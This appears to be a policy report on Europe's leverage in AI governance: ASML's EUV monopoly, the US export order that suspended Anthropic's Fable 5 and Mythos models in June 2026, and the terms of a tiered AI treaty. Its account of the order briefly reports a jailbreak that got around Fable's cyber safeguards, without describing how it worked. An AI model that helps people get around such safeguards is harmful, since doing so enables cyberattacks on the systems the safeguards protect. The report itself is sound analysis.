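The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to a US bill to curb ASML's sales by telling parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced an appeal of his own (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). If the bill passes anyway, the government will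 ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article that relays Reuters.

None of these accounts mentions a Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines from American customers, even though ASML's business is at stake. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing in China would cut its revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If the Dutch don't use the monopoly to defend ASML, they are unlikely to use it to stop American AI companies from training larger models.

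Lobbying may still have had some effect. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego had said the bill needs changes and might be delayed until 2027 because its text is too broad.

The MATCH Act would also weaken Europe's bargaining position with China. At present the Netherlands can offer Chinese factories machines and repairs, or withdraw them, as part of a deal on AI. The bill would remove both options, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that only Congress could relax the ban. President Trump might not enforce it strictly, but a Chinese negotiator could hardly rely on that for long.

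### If EUV deliveries stopped

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines on 1 January 2027, chipmakers would keep using those already sold, about 385 judging by ASML's yearly sales. Normal deliveries would add 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 each year after that.

A simple model shows how slowly a halt would work. It assumes that:

- a new machine takes a year to add to the number of AI chips in data centres, because chipmakers have to install it, process the wafers and package the chips
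- AI keeps a constant share of EUV capacity, and the chips don't improve
- the world has 100 units of AI chips at the end of 2027, of which factories made 40 that year.

Each year's output then depends on the average number of machines in use the year before. That average is about 352 for 2026. For 2028 it would be 525 with normal deliveries, but only 385 after a halt. Output in 2029 would therefore be:

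- with normal deliveries: 40 × 525/352 ≈ 60 units
- after a halt: 40 × 385/352 ≈ 44 units

| End of year | Stock with normal deliveries | Stock after a halt | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 2028 | 149 | 144 | 3% |
| 2029 | 208 | 187 | 10% |
| 2030 | 280 | 231 | 18% |

The difference would be hard to notice for two years and would reach 10% only after three. Even then, the stock would be growing by 30% a year. The result doesn't depend much on the starting figures. If factories made 60 of the first 100 units in 2027, the shortfall at the end of 2029 would be 12%.

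Chipmakers could delay the effect further by making fewer phone and computer chips. If AI chips and their memory use 20% of EUV capacity, raising that share to 27% would make up the whole loss in 2029, and other products would lose only about a tenth of their capacity. Better chip designs would also keep total computing power rising. Prices would rise much sooner because buyers would anticipate the shortage.

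At its usual pace, the frontier would gain about 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in three years, more than twice Mistral's current distance from it. Halting deliveries is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous model that is only months away.

Ending repairs would work faster. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, but it gives no source for the figure. If the same is true of EUV factories elsewhere, ending repairs worldwide would affect AI companies sooner, but it would also affect everyone who buys phones, cars and medical equipment, including Europeans.

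### A threat to the United States

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions: the leading power has no easy substitute, it would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and the middle power can withstand escalation for at least as long as the dispute lasts. A threat by the Dutch government to stop EUV deliveries unless the United States accepted a universal cap on training would have to meet all three.

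The machines that chipmakers already own are a good substitute for new ones for the first two or three years, which is probably longer than the dispute would last. The threat therefore seems not to meet the first condition, even though no other company could replace ASML.

The second condition depends on timing. American companies might eventually lose far more money than the Netherlands, because they are planning on a rapidly growing supply of chips, but the Dutch would lose money first. ASML expects sales of €44 to €45 billion in 2026, and in 2024 it spent €16 billion on suppliers, most of them in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Much of that income would stop within months, long before an American laboratory ran short of chips.

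Europe would fail the third condition. Washington could hold back light sources from San Diego, refuse to license the chips for the EU's gigafactories or cut off access to American models, as it did for almost three weeks in June 2026. It could also threaten Europe's defence or its banks. One of the former officials Dylan interviewed could not imagine the Dutch winning such an exchange.

Other writers see ASML as a stronger lever. Chatham House describes it as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. They are right about the damage ASML could do, but neither asks whether the Dutch could withstand the response, which was the deciding question in Dylan's interviews.

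A coalition would make the third condition easier to meet. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts that ASML alone has given the Dutch almost no leverage and proposes pooling it with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment and other chokepoints. Washington would then have to punish several allies at once, including the suppliers of memory for its own AI chips. As guywj admits, it might still pressure them one at a time. The proposal's goal is access to American frontier models, a much smaller request than asking the United States to stop building them.

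### A condition on chipmakers

Some advocates of slower AI development suggest a less direct approach, in which ASML would sell machines and servicing only to chipmakers that promised not to supply AI companies that break agreed limits on training. The rule could reach laboratories anywhere without a treaty. Very few companies buy EUV machines, so ASML's dealings with chipmakers would be easy to supervise.

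The later steps would be much harder. The largest buyer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells the finished processors to cloud companies, which rent them to laboratories. If a laboratory trained a model above the limit, TSMC would have no way of knowing, so Nvidia and the cloud companies would have to pass the condition on in their own contracts and report what their customers did.

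TSMC would also have to choose between a Dutch rule and its American customers, who provide about three quarters of its revenue. Washington would probably treat the rule as a sanction on American companies and respond as it would to an open threat. If the United States had signed a universal cap, the same rule would be far less provocative, because it would enforce a promise Washington had already made.

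A milder version would give priority on ASML's waiting list to chipmakers that agreed to report how many AI chips they made and for whom. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst's estimate that TSMC will get 38 of the 88 EUV machines expected in 2027 but wants about 45. Reporting would require much less of TSMC than refusing customers, and an inspectorate could use the reports to decide where to look for large clusters.

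### Sales records and repairs

ASML would be most useful to an agreement that the United States and China already wanted. Inspectors under a compute cap have to know how many AI chips exist, and they can check the declared number against the factories able to make them. ASML knows where it delivered each EUV machine, and its engineers work alongside the machines for years. One machine can print the finest layers of several hundred thousand large AI chips a year, so inspectors would want to account for every one.

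Withholding repairs would give the agreement a penalty short of sanctions or force. If a chip factory refused inspection, ASML would stop sending parts and engineers, and the factory's output would decline over the following year or so. Output could recover if the factory let the inspectors in. The penalty would be too slow to stop a training run on chips that a company already had, but it would discourage a state from building up a secret supply of chips.

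China would be the difficult case. Its AI chips are made with DUV machines, which also make ordinary chips, and it has more than 300 ASML systems. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so ending new sales would have little immediate effect on them. Servicing matters more than new sales. A servicing ban like the one in the MATCH Act would remove ASML's engineers from Chinese factories, and a treaty would lose some of the people best placed to observe what happens there.

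Beijing would also need to trust ASML. Dylan mentions reports that the company's chief executive offered in 2023 to spy on China. If the Chinese government believed those reports, it would probably not accept ASML as a neutral record-keeper, so an international inspectorate would have to hold the records and give both powers equal access.

This use of ASML meets Dylan's conditions more easily because the United States would have no reason to retaliate. It could earn Europe a better place in the agreement, though it cannot force a superpower to sign. The Netherlands would have a strong claim to one of the extra council seats that MIRI's draft allows, perhaps stronger than France's.

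### Whose lever it is

The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. An EU regulation of 2021 lists the sensitive goods that need a licence and leaves each decision to the country where the exporter is based. It also lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security, and the Dutch used this power to control DUV machines. France has no vote on Dutch licences, even though ASML owns a stake in Mistral.

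Export licences would give the Netherlands more leverage over some ASML customers than others. A general EU authorisation lets companies export most listed goods to the United States without applying for a licence each time, but it does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, where most of ASML's EUV customers have their factories. The Netherlands could therefore pressure American AI companies more easily through sales to TSMC than through sales to American chipmakers.

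The EU could act over Dutch objections only in unusual circumstances. Its 2023 law against economic coercion allows countermeasures, including export restrictions, once a qualified majority of governments has found that a foreign country is trying to coerce the EU or one of its members. The MATCH Act might count as coercion, but an American refusal to limit its own AI companies would not, because it puts no pressure on Europe to change its laws. Using ASML as leverage more widely would require both the Commission and the Dutch government to agree.

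Even the Dutch government did not fully control ASML during the earlier talks. According to Dylan, the number of machines ASML was sending to China in 2023 surprised ministers, although they had issued the licences. A government that wanted to offer ASML's records to a treaty body would first need complete records of its own.

France can influence the decision mainly by reducing what it would cost the Dutch. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Macron, standing beside Jetten in Paris on 2 December, said Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". That promise would be more credible if France and Germany agreed in advance to share ASML's losses from American or Chinese retaliation. Germany would have its own reasons to join, since Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders along with ASML. Without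 such an agreement, a French offer to use ASML in negotiations would commit a company and a government that France does not control.

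## Whether Europe would accept junior status to the United States

Junior status means relying on American frontier models, on terms Washington can change, instead of building one's own. Europe is already close to that position, because most of its cloud computing, nearly all its AI chips and the best models its companies use come from the United States. Accepting it by treaty would be a much larger step. A bank that rents an American cloud today can switch to a European one next year, but a state that joined a tiered regime would break the treaty if it let its companies train a frontier model.

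### Dependence without a treaty

EU figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) show that the bloc relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to a French deputy's written question published by the Assemblée nationale.

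On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a package of laws to reduce this dependence. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe must not rely on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and power grids. But Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement under the proposal, and that suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European alternatives, accused the Commission of weakening the package under American pressure.

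In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips and to bring its technology security rules into line with Washington's. A negotiator should confirm the exact wording in the published statement. At the price Mistral paid in 2026, $40 billion would buy about 665,000 GB300 chips, with five times the computing power that the seven gigafactories must have at full size. The figure is a statement of intent, like the later letters between the Commission and the chipmakers, and private companies would have to do most of the buying.

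The United States has already sorted EU members into formal tiers. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, grouped countries by how freely they could import advanced chips. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in the first tier and faced few limits. The other 17 were in the second, with a default ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100s per country up to 2027. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, describes this as a split between western Europe and much of eastern Europe (Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*), though Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal were also in the second tier. If a ceiling of that size had lasted, Poland, the Czech Republic, Greece and Portugal would have needed special permission from Washington to complete the gigafactories they now want.

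The Commission complained that the rule divided the single market. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". They were asking Washington to put all 27 countries in the top tier. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

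### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. In spring 2026 the company shared Mythos only with selected organisations, most of them American, and left the EU out. Washington opposed wider access at the time, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms".

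By early June Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a negotiated agreement, but an ENISA source told Agence Europe that access was not yet confirmed. Later reports that ENISA lost the model may therefore mean that it lost only an offer of access. A few days later Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which was built on Mythos with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities.

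On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and 11:21 p.m. in Brussels, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models kept working.

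The US government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, reportedly found by researchers at Amazon. Officials said they had first tried to persuade Anthropic. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours", a senior White House official told Politico, in a passage quoted by the privacy association IAPP. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

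Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying that standard would prevent anyone from releasing a new frontier model. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

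Some observers suspected a different motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security. Shamir thinks Washington may have wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Either way, Europe was probably not the target. That is only partly reassuring for Europeans, because it means they can lose access over a dispute they have no part in and could not prevent by behaving well.

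### Brussels asks to be trusted

The Commission's first public response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He also concluded that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The next day Virkkunen repeated her wording from January 2025. She wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, and "will remain a trusted partner" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

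Britain, a closer ally, fared no better. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but when the prime minister's office asked for an exemption, the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

The G7 leaders met at Evian three days after the order. Over dinner, several delegations suggested a scheme to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, under which countries or companies that Washington accepted as "trusted partners" could use the most advanced American models (The Next Web, *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). The National (2026) expected the Europeans to stay out of the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for trusted status instead. President Macron, the host, predicted progress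 on access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Reuters).

This is the best evidence so far that European governments would accept access on American terms. Washington would choose the partners and could presumably drop them. But nobody at Evian is reported to have asked Europe to stop building models in return, so the scheme would formalise Europe's dependence while leaving it free to build its own models. Anyone drafting an offer should find out how far the talks got after June.

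Europeans also turned to another American supplier. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in the process of giving ENISA and NATO access to GPT-5.5, according to Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. Later in the month a senior EU policymaker discussed the ban in Washington. Virkkunen had also raised it with the administration and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

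Washington first let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected government organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Lutnick attributed this to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026, Fortune). Anthropic then reopened Fable worldwide, so Europeans regained access on conditions that the American government and an American company had settled between themselves.

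Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, has since described the EU's cybersecurity action plan as "a blueprint to organize access to the models" but stressed that it should not create a dependence on them, IAPP reported.

### The reaction in Paris

French politicians were much angrier than the Commission and unusually united. Shamir notes that Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and declared that "the AI wars have started". On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", according to IAPP. Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, said countries without their own models would increasingly depend on other powers, and called for faster support for Mistral. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) includes similar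 statements from the conservative candidate Bruno Retailleau and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who both warned that a country in this position could be cut off.

In parliament on 17 June, Paul Midy compared the choice to de Gaulle's pursuit of the bomb in *Accès à Fable 5*, a question he asked on behalf of Attal's group. He said everyone had laughed, but France had succeeded after 15 years of heavy investment. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, agreed with the comparison and pointed to an extra €650 million that the prime minister had announced that morning. At about the same time, the government said in answer to a question from the deputy Xavier Albertini that France must depend only on itself in defence. It was replacing the American company Palantir with a French supplier at the domestic intelligence service.

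Meta alone plans to spend $125 billion on equipment and buildings this year. France's extra €650 million would cover little more than two days of that.

These politicians' answer to the cut-off was to build more French AI, and none of the statements above proposes a limit on American models. French voters may be less eager. Only 8% want to speed up AI development in France and Europe, according to an OpinionWay poll in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. CeSIA, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for stricter rules. Still, the poll suggests that a president who accepted a universal cap would have more public support than the June statements imply. It is much weaker evidence of support for a tiered regime, which would slow down French AI and leave American AI alone, since a person can oppose faster development without wanting to depend on the United States.

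### How much Europe lost in 18 days

The order probably had very little effect on Europe. Shamir argued a week after it that most European businesses did not need the most capable model. GPT-5.5 could do much of the same work and was still available, as were open models a few months behind. Many companies already preferred cheaper Chinese models because they choose models by price and task. American models were not yet deeply embedded in European public services.

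He also predicted that Washington would soon relent, because the order barred foreign researchers at American laboratories from the models they were helping to develop. Washington relented within two weeks.

Both arguments depend on the episode having affected only one company, for 18 days. If Washington had stopped OpenAI and Google as well, European users would have had to fall back on open models, and Mistral's best was then about 16 months behind the frontier. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French government's AI and Digital Council, also warned against playing down the event, on the grounds that it was a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

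Aura Salla, a conservative Finnish MEP, thought Europe might have gained from the shutdown. She argued that it was "better off without these models" because they created serious cyber risks and lacked adequate safeguards. Shamir answers that defenders need the models to find and repair flaws before attackers do. His argument is stronger as long as the models exist, since keeping Fable out of Finland does not stop someone elsewhere from using it against a Finnish power station. Salla's concern would carry more weight under a universal cap, which would prevent anyone from having the next such model.

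Salla did not support European dependence on the United States. In an earlier debate, she wanted Europe to deal with American technology companies only on a reciprocal basis, and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei asked for "equivalent firepower" to Mythos (Agence Europe).

### The case for accepting

A European government could make a respectable argument for junior status. Europe cannot catch up with the American laboratories, so it would give up little by promising not to build frontier models. Access to American models would give it most of the benefits without the expense of building its own. It already depends on the United States for its defence and has lived well under that arrangement for decades.

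#### Europe cannot catch up

An essay from the Brussels university VUB, written just after the cut-off, calls it "simply impossible" for Europe to build a model that competes with the best. Its main reason is that the best models increasingly help to improve themselves, so the leaders' advantage grows. The United States and China also control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites.

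This is probably right about leading the field. Staying within a year or so of the frontier is a different aim, and Mistral's Large 4 came within ten months of it in October using a 10-megawatt cluster. A fallback model only has to keep a bank or a ministry running through a dispute, which is a much lower standard than beating Claude Fable 5.2. The premise therefore supports giving up an expensive race for first place, but it does not support a tiered treaty with a strict cap, which would also forbid second-best models.

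Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggests that Europe should concentrate on smaller and more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify a race. If she is right, Europe has less need to train frontier models, but also less need for access to American ones.

#### Access gives most of the benefit

For ordinary work, Europe seems to benefit from American models as much as the United States does, without paying to train them. A law firm in Lyon gets the same help from an American model as a law firm in Boston. The exceptions are areas where the US government has a reason to keep the best models for itself, above all cybersecurity.

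The cryptography announcement of December 2026 is an example. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when (Anthropic (2026)). American agencies warned the public on 2 December but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the centre had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic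 research*).

The companies' statement mentions only the American government, so it is unclear whether France or the EU knew in advance. No EU country belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance through which Britain usually receives such information, but the United States also shares secrets directly with France and Germany. A negotiator should ask ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, when it learned of the weaknesses and from whom.

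A contract for access to released models would not have helped, because the models that found the weaknesses were still internal. Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial models from developing such attacks. This is sensible for public safety, but it means that a junior partner with access to the commercial product must still wait for the senior partner to decide when to share its early discoveries.

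#### The United States already protects Europe

NATO shows that European countries can accept a dependent position by treaty. Most of them rely on American nuclear weapons that only the US president can use, and in return they have had decades of peace.

Europe has less reason to rely on American promises of access to AI models than on the American nuclear guarantee. American soldiers in Germany and Poland would be among the first casualties of a Russian attack, so Washington could hardly stay out, which makes its guarantee more credible. Cutting off access to a model would put no American soldiers at risk. Withdrawing the nuclear guarantee would also be a historic break, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable with one letter on a Friday evening and reversed itself before the summer holidays. Because access is so easy to withdraw and restore, a president will be more tempted to use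 it as a threat.

Nor has protection kept American pressure away. The Trump administration demanded that Denmark, a founding member of NATO, give up Greenland.

### Whether Europe could believe the promise

If a cut-off like June's happened every year and lasted 18 days, Europe would still have access to American models 95% of the time. But that average doesn't show how the damage occurs.

Suppose a bank uses an American model to check payments. A sudden outage costs it €2 million a day, and keeping a European model on standby costs €3 million a year. An 18-day cut-off would cost €36 million, so the standby model pays for itself if such a cut-off happens more than once every 12 years. After June 2026, few risk managers would assume that cut-offs will be rarer than that. A tiered treaty would stop European companies from keeping the standby model up to date, so the model would become less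 useful every year.

The threat of an outage could do Europe more harm than an outage itself. Once European payments, hospitals and tax offices ran on American models, the United States could use that threat in any dispute over trade, technology rules or territory, even without stating it.

The next cut-off could also be more precise. The June order hurt Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and this harm helped to end the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls that establish users' nationality. With those controls, the US government could cut off French users without cutting off Americans, which would be far less damaging politically.

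The June episode can be read more charitably. An IAPP commentary calls it a security problem that needs better governance and rejects the idea that it was Europe's kill switch, though the commentary also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they pose (IAPP). The government had a security reason, though Anthropic found it weak, and lifted the controls once it was satisfied. On this view, clear rules for withdrawing a model would solve much of the problem.

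Clear rules would help with sincere security concerns. They would help less with a president who wanted to use access as pressure, because the president could still cite national security. The June order required no vote in Congress or consultation with allies, and the power to issue another remained after it was withdrawn. A promise by one administration would have the same weakness unless its terms gave Europe something that worked without American permission.

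Shamir proposes that Europe host more of the data centres that American companies need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies. But a reader commenting on the article points out that the order bound Anthropic as an American company, so it would have applied equally to servers in Europe.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that makes the "Vassal's Wager", a bet on a superpower in the race to superintelligence, risks its survival, not just outages. The bet succeeds only if the United States wins the race without provoking a war, keeps control of what it has built, and then treats its allies well even though it no longer needs their chips, markets or bases.

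Even if each of these three outcomes has a generous 70% chance, given the ones before it, the ally has about a one-in-three chance of doing well (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Junior status gives Europe no influence over the first two outcomes and little over the third.

The argument is strong against Europeans who think loyalty will be enough, but weaker as a reason to refuse junior status, because refusing doesn't change the odds much. If France stayed outside a tiered regime and kept Mistral 16 months behind, it would still suffer from a lost war or an uncontrolled American AI. The Wager instead supports a limit that also stops the United States. If progress levels off first, Europe would only be choosing between suppliers and could treat the choice as ordinary trade policy.

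### France, Germany, Poland and the Baltic states

No European government has had to vote on a tiered regime, so any comparison has to rest on interests and past behaviour.

| | Own AI developer | Tier in the Diffusion Rule | US role in defence | Probable view of a tiered regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | First | Ally, but France has its own deterrent | Refusal |
| Germany | Special rights in Cohere | First | Hosts US troops and nuclear bombs | Divided |
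| Poland | None near the frontier | Second | Hosts US troops and buys US weapons | Acceptance possible, at a price |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | None near the frontier | Second | Rely on NATO against Russia | Acceptance likely if Washington insists |

France has the most to lose and, as an independent nuclear power, needs American goodwill the least. Judging by the June statements, a French refusal to accept junior status would probably outlast Macron, since his possible successors are competing over who would support Mistral more.

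Germany would lose less, because it has no laboratory of its own near the frontier. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said on election night in 2025 that Europe should gradually become independent of the United States, yet Germany has ordered American F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs stored on its soil. Its stake in Cohere suggests that it prefers having several suppliers to having a purely European one. After the cut-off, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore, according to Nolan. Germany might accept a tiered regime that left room for such partners.

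Poland is often considered the most pro-American large country in the EU, and about 10,000 US troops were stationed there in 2025. Yet it has joined the European research laboratory EFAI and wants an AI gigafactory. It also learned from the Diffusion Rule that loyalty in defence did not guarantee first-tier treatment in AI. A Polish government would probably ask for at least the same access as Germany and a written guarantee of continued American protection.

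The Baltic states have the strongest reason to accept junior status. They have no frontier developer to give up, and they face constant Russian cyberattacks, so the best defensive models are more useful to them than to Portugal. In 2025, Estonia arranged for its secondary schools to use ChatGPT. But the Baltic states would also be in the most danger if the United States cut off access during a crisis with Russia, so even their governments might want a European model in reserve.

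These differences would matter if the Council decided by qualified majority. France would then need allies to block a tiered regime, and Germany would be the most valuable, so an American negotiator should try to win Germany's support first.

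## Drafting an offer and testing it

European governments are unlikely to limit their own models in return for a promise that an American president can cancel. A workable offer has to keep its value even if the two sides fall out. The United States can deliver a benefit before Europe gives anything up, or the agreement can release Europe from its limit as soon as the United States breaks its word. The second option works only if Europe still has the chips and researchers to resume training.

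### Five inducements and what would hold them in place

#### Guaranteed access with the weights in Europe

An American company would install a working copy of its model in a European data centre. European staff would run it, but the weights (the trained parameters) would stay encrypted except inside the chips, which would make them hard to steal. Whether Washington can end access depends on who holds the decryption key. If the company has to renew the key from California every month, Washington can forbid the renewal, but the copy keeps working if a European authority holds the key.

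Without updates, the copy would still fall 14 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a year at the frontier's usual pace, so much of the promise concerns models that don't exist yet. A release clause can protect that part of the promise by letting Europe train without a limit if an update is late, until the update arrives.

The clause would worry Washington more if Europe had more computing hardware, and it would be a weak threat before the end of 2027. The chips at Mistral's French site would need about 16 months to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 200 megawatts of capacity that Mistral plans for the end of 2027 could complete it in three and a half months if it all worked as one cluster.

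Hardware also limits how many people could use the copy. Negele and colleagues put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5% and the United States' at roughly 75%. If Washington cut off access to the American servers, European sites could not take over all the work at once, so governments would need to decide in advance that hospitals, payments and power grids come first.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies middle powers, prefers a commercial bargain. European countries would build data centres quickly, rent them to American AI companies and demand that any model sold in the United States also be sold in Europe. Leicht would sign with the companies instead of Washington, because a company with a large investment in Europe would lobby against a cut-off. But Anthropic already had strong reasons to lobby in June 2026, and its models stayed off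 for 18 days. Such contracts would be useful alongside a local copy, but they would not be a good replacement for it.

#### A vote in the supervising body

A vote on an advisory council would be a small concession from Washington, but it would also be of little value to Europe. The vote would be worth much more if American companies needed the council's approval for larger training runs and European members could withhold that approval.

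The United States could still ignore a decision it disliked, since the data centres are on its territory. Europe's best means of enforcement is its market. If the EU admitted only models with the council's certificate, a company that defied the council would lose its European customers. Europeans would lose the model too, so they would probably use this power only in serious cases.

The US government does not currently want such a council. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

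#### Hosting inspection and testing

Europe could host the inspectors, the test laboratories and the records of chip sales, much as Vienna hosts the IAEA. European specialists would have access to frontier models before release, which few of them have now. If the rules required it, European governments would also learn of discoveries like the December cryptography findings at the same time as the US government. The Paris Call would be a natural starting point because, according to the Élysée text, its signatories' points of consensus include verification and rigorous evaluation standards.

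Being based in Europe would not guarantee independence, though. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban is based in The Hague, and in 2002 the United States persuaded its members to dismiss the director-general, José Bustani. American companies could also stop sending models. A better rule would forbid companies to use a new model, even internally, until it has passed the tests, so that withholding it would delay their own work. The US government would have to enforce that rule, which makes hosting the easiest of the five inducements to take back.

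#### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives European countries machines that none of them would build alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to do the same for AI research. EFAI, the laboratory that European leaders launched in December, is a small step in that direction. According to the Élysée, private partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits have promised €800 million, and the 100 million GPU hours a year are for five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

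At €2 per chip-hour, the computing time would be worth about €1 billion, roughly as much as the starting budget. If the chips are H100s, it would total about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP over five years, barely enough for one training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Finishing such a run in three months would take about 71,000 GB300s, which would cost €3.7 billion, not including buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments.

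A purely European laboratory would be a poor inducement in a tiered regime, because the treaty would forbid its largest training runs. It would need American members that contributed their best methods. If the computers were in the United States, the American government could shut the Europeans out, as the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. The laboratory could survive an American exit if the computers were in Europe and any member that left forfeited its contribution while the others kept the model weights. American companies would probably refuse to share their most valuable methods on those terms, but they might accept a joint laboratory for safety research.

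#### Chips and investment

Chips are the easiest inducement to make credible, because they keep working after delivery. If they arrived before the European limit took effect, Washington could not easily take them back, provided that the contract guaranteed spare parts and ruled out any means of disabling them remotely. The seven gigafactories must reach the equivalent of 600,000 H100s at full size. The EU tender's scale rates a GB300 at 4.55 H100s, so that would take about 132,000 GB300s, costing just under €7 billion. At the 16-bit precision common in training, a GB300 equals only about 2.5 H100s, so it would take about 240,000 GB300s, costing €12.5 billion. An offer should therefore state the number of chips.

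They would also strengthen the other promises, since Europe could serve more people from a local copy and train faster if the United States broke its word. For the same reason, Washington would probably want to deliver them in yearly instalments. Any delay would then warn Europe before it had lost much.

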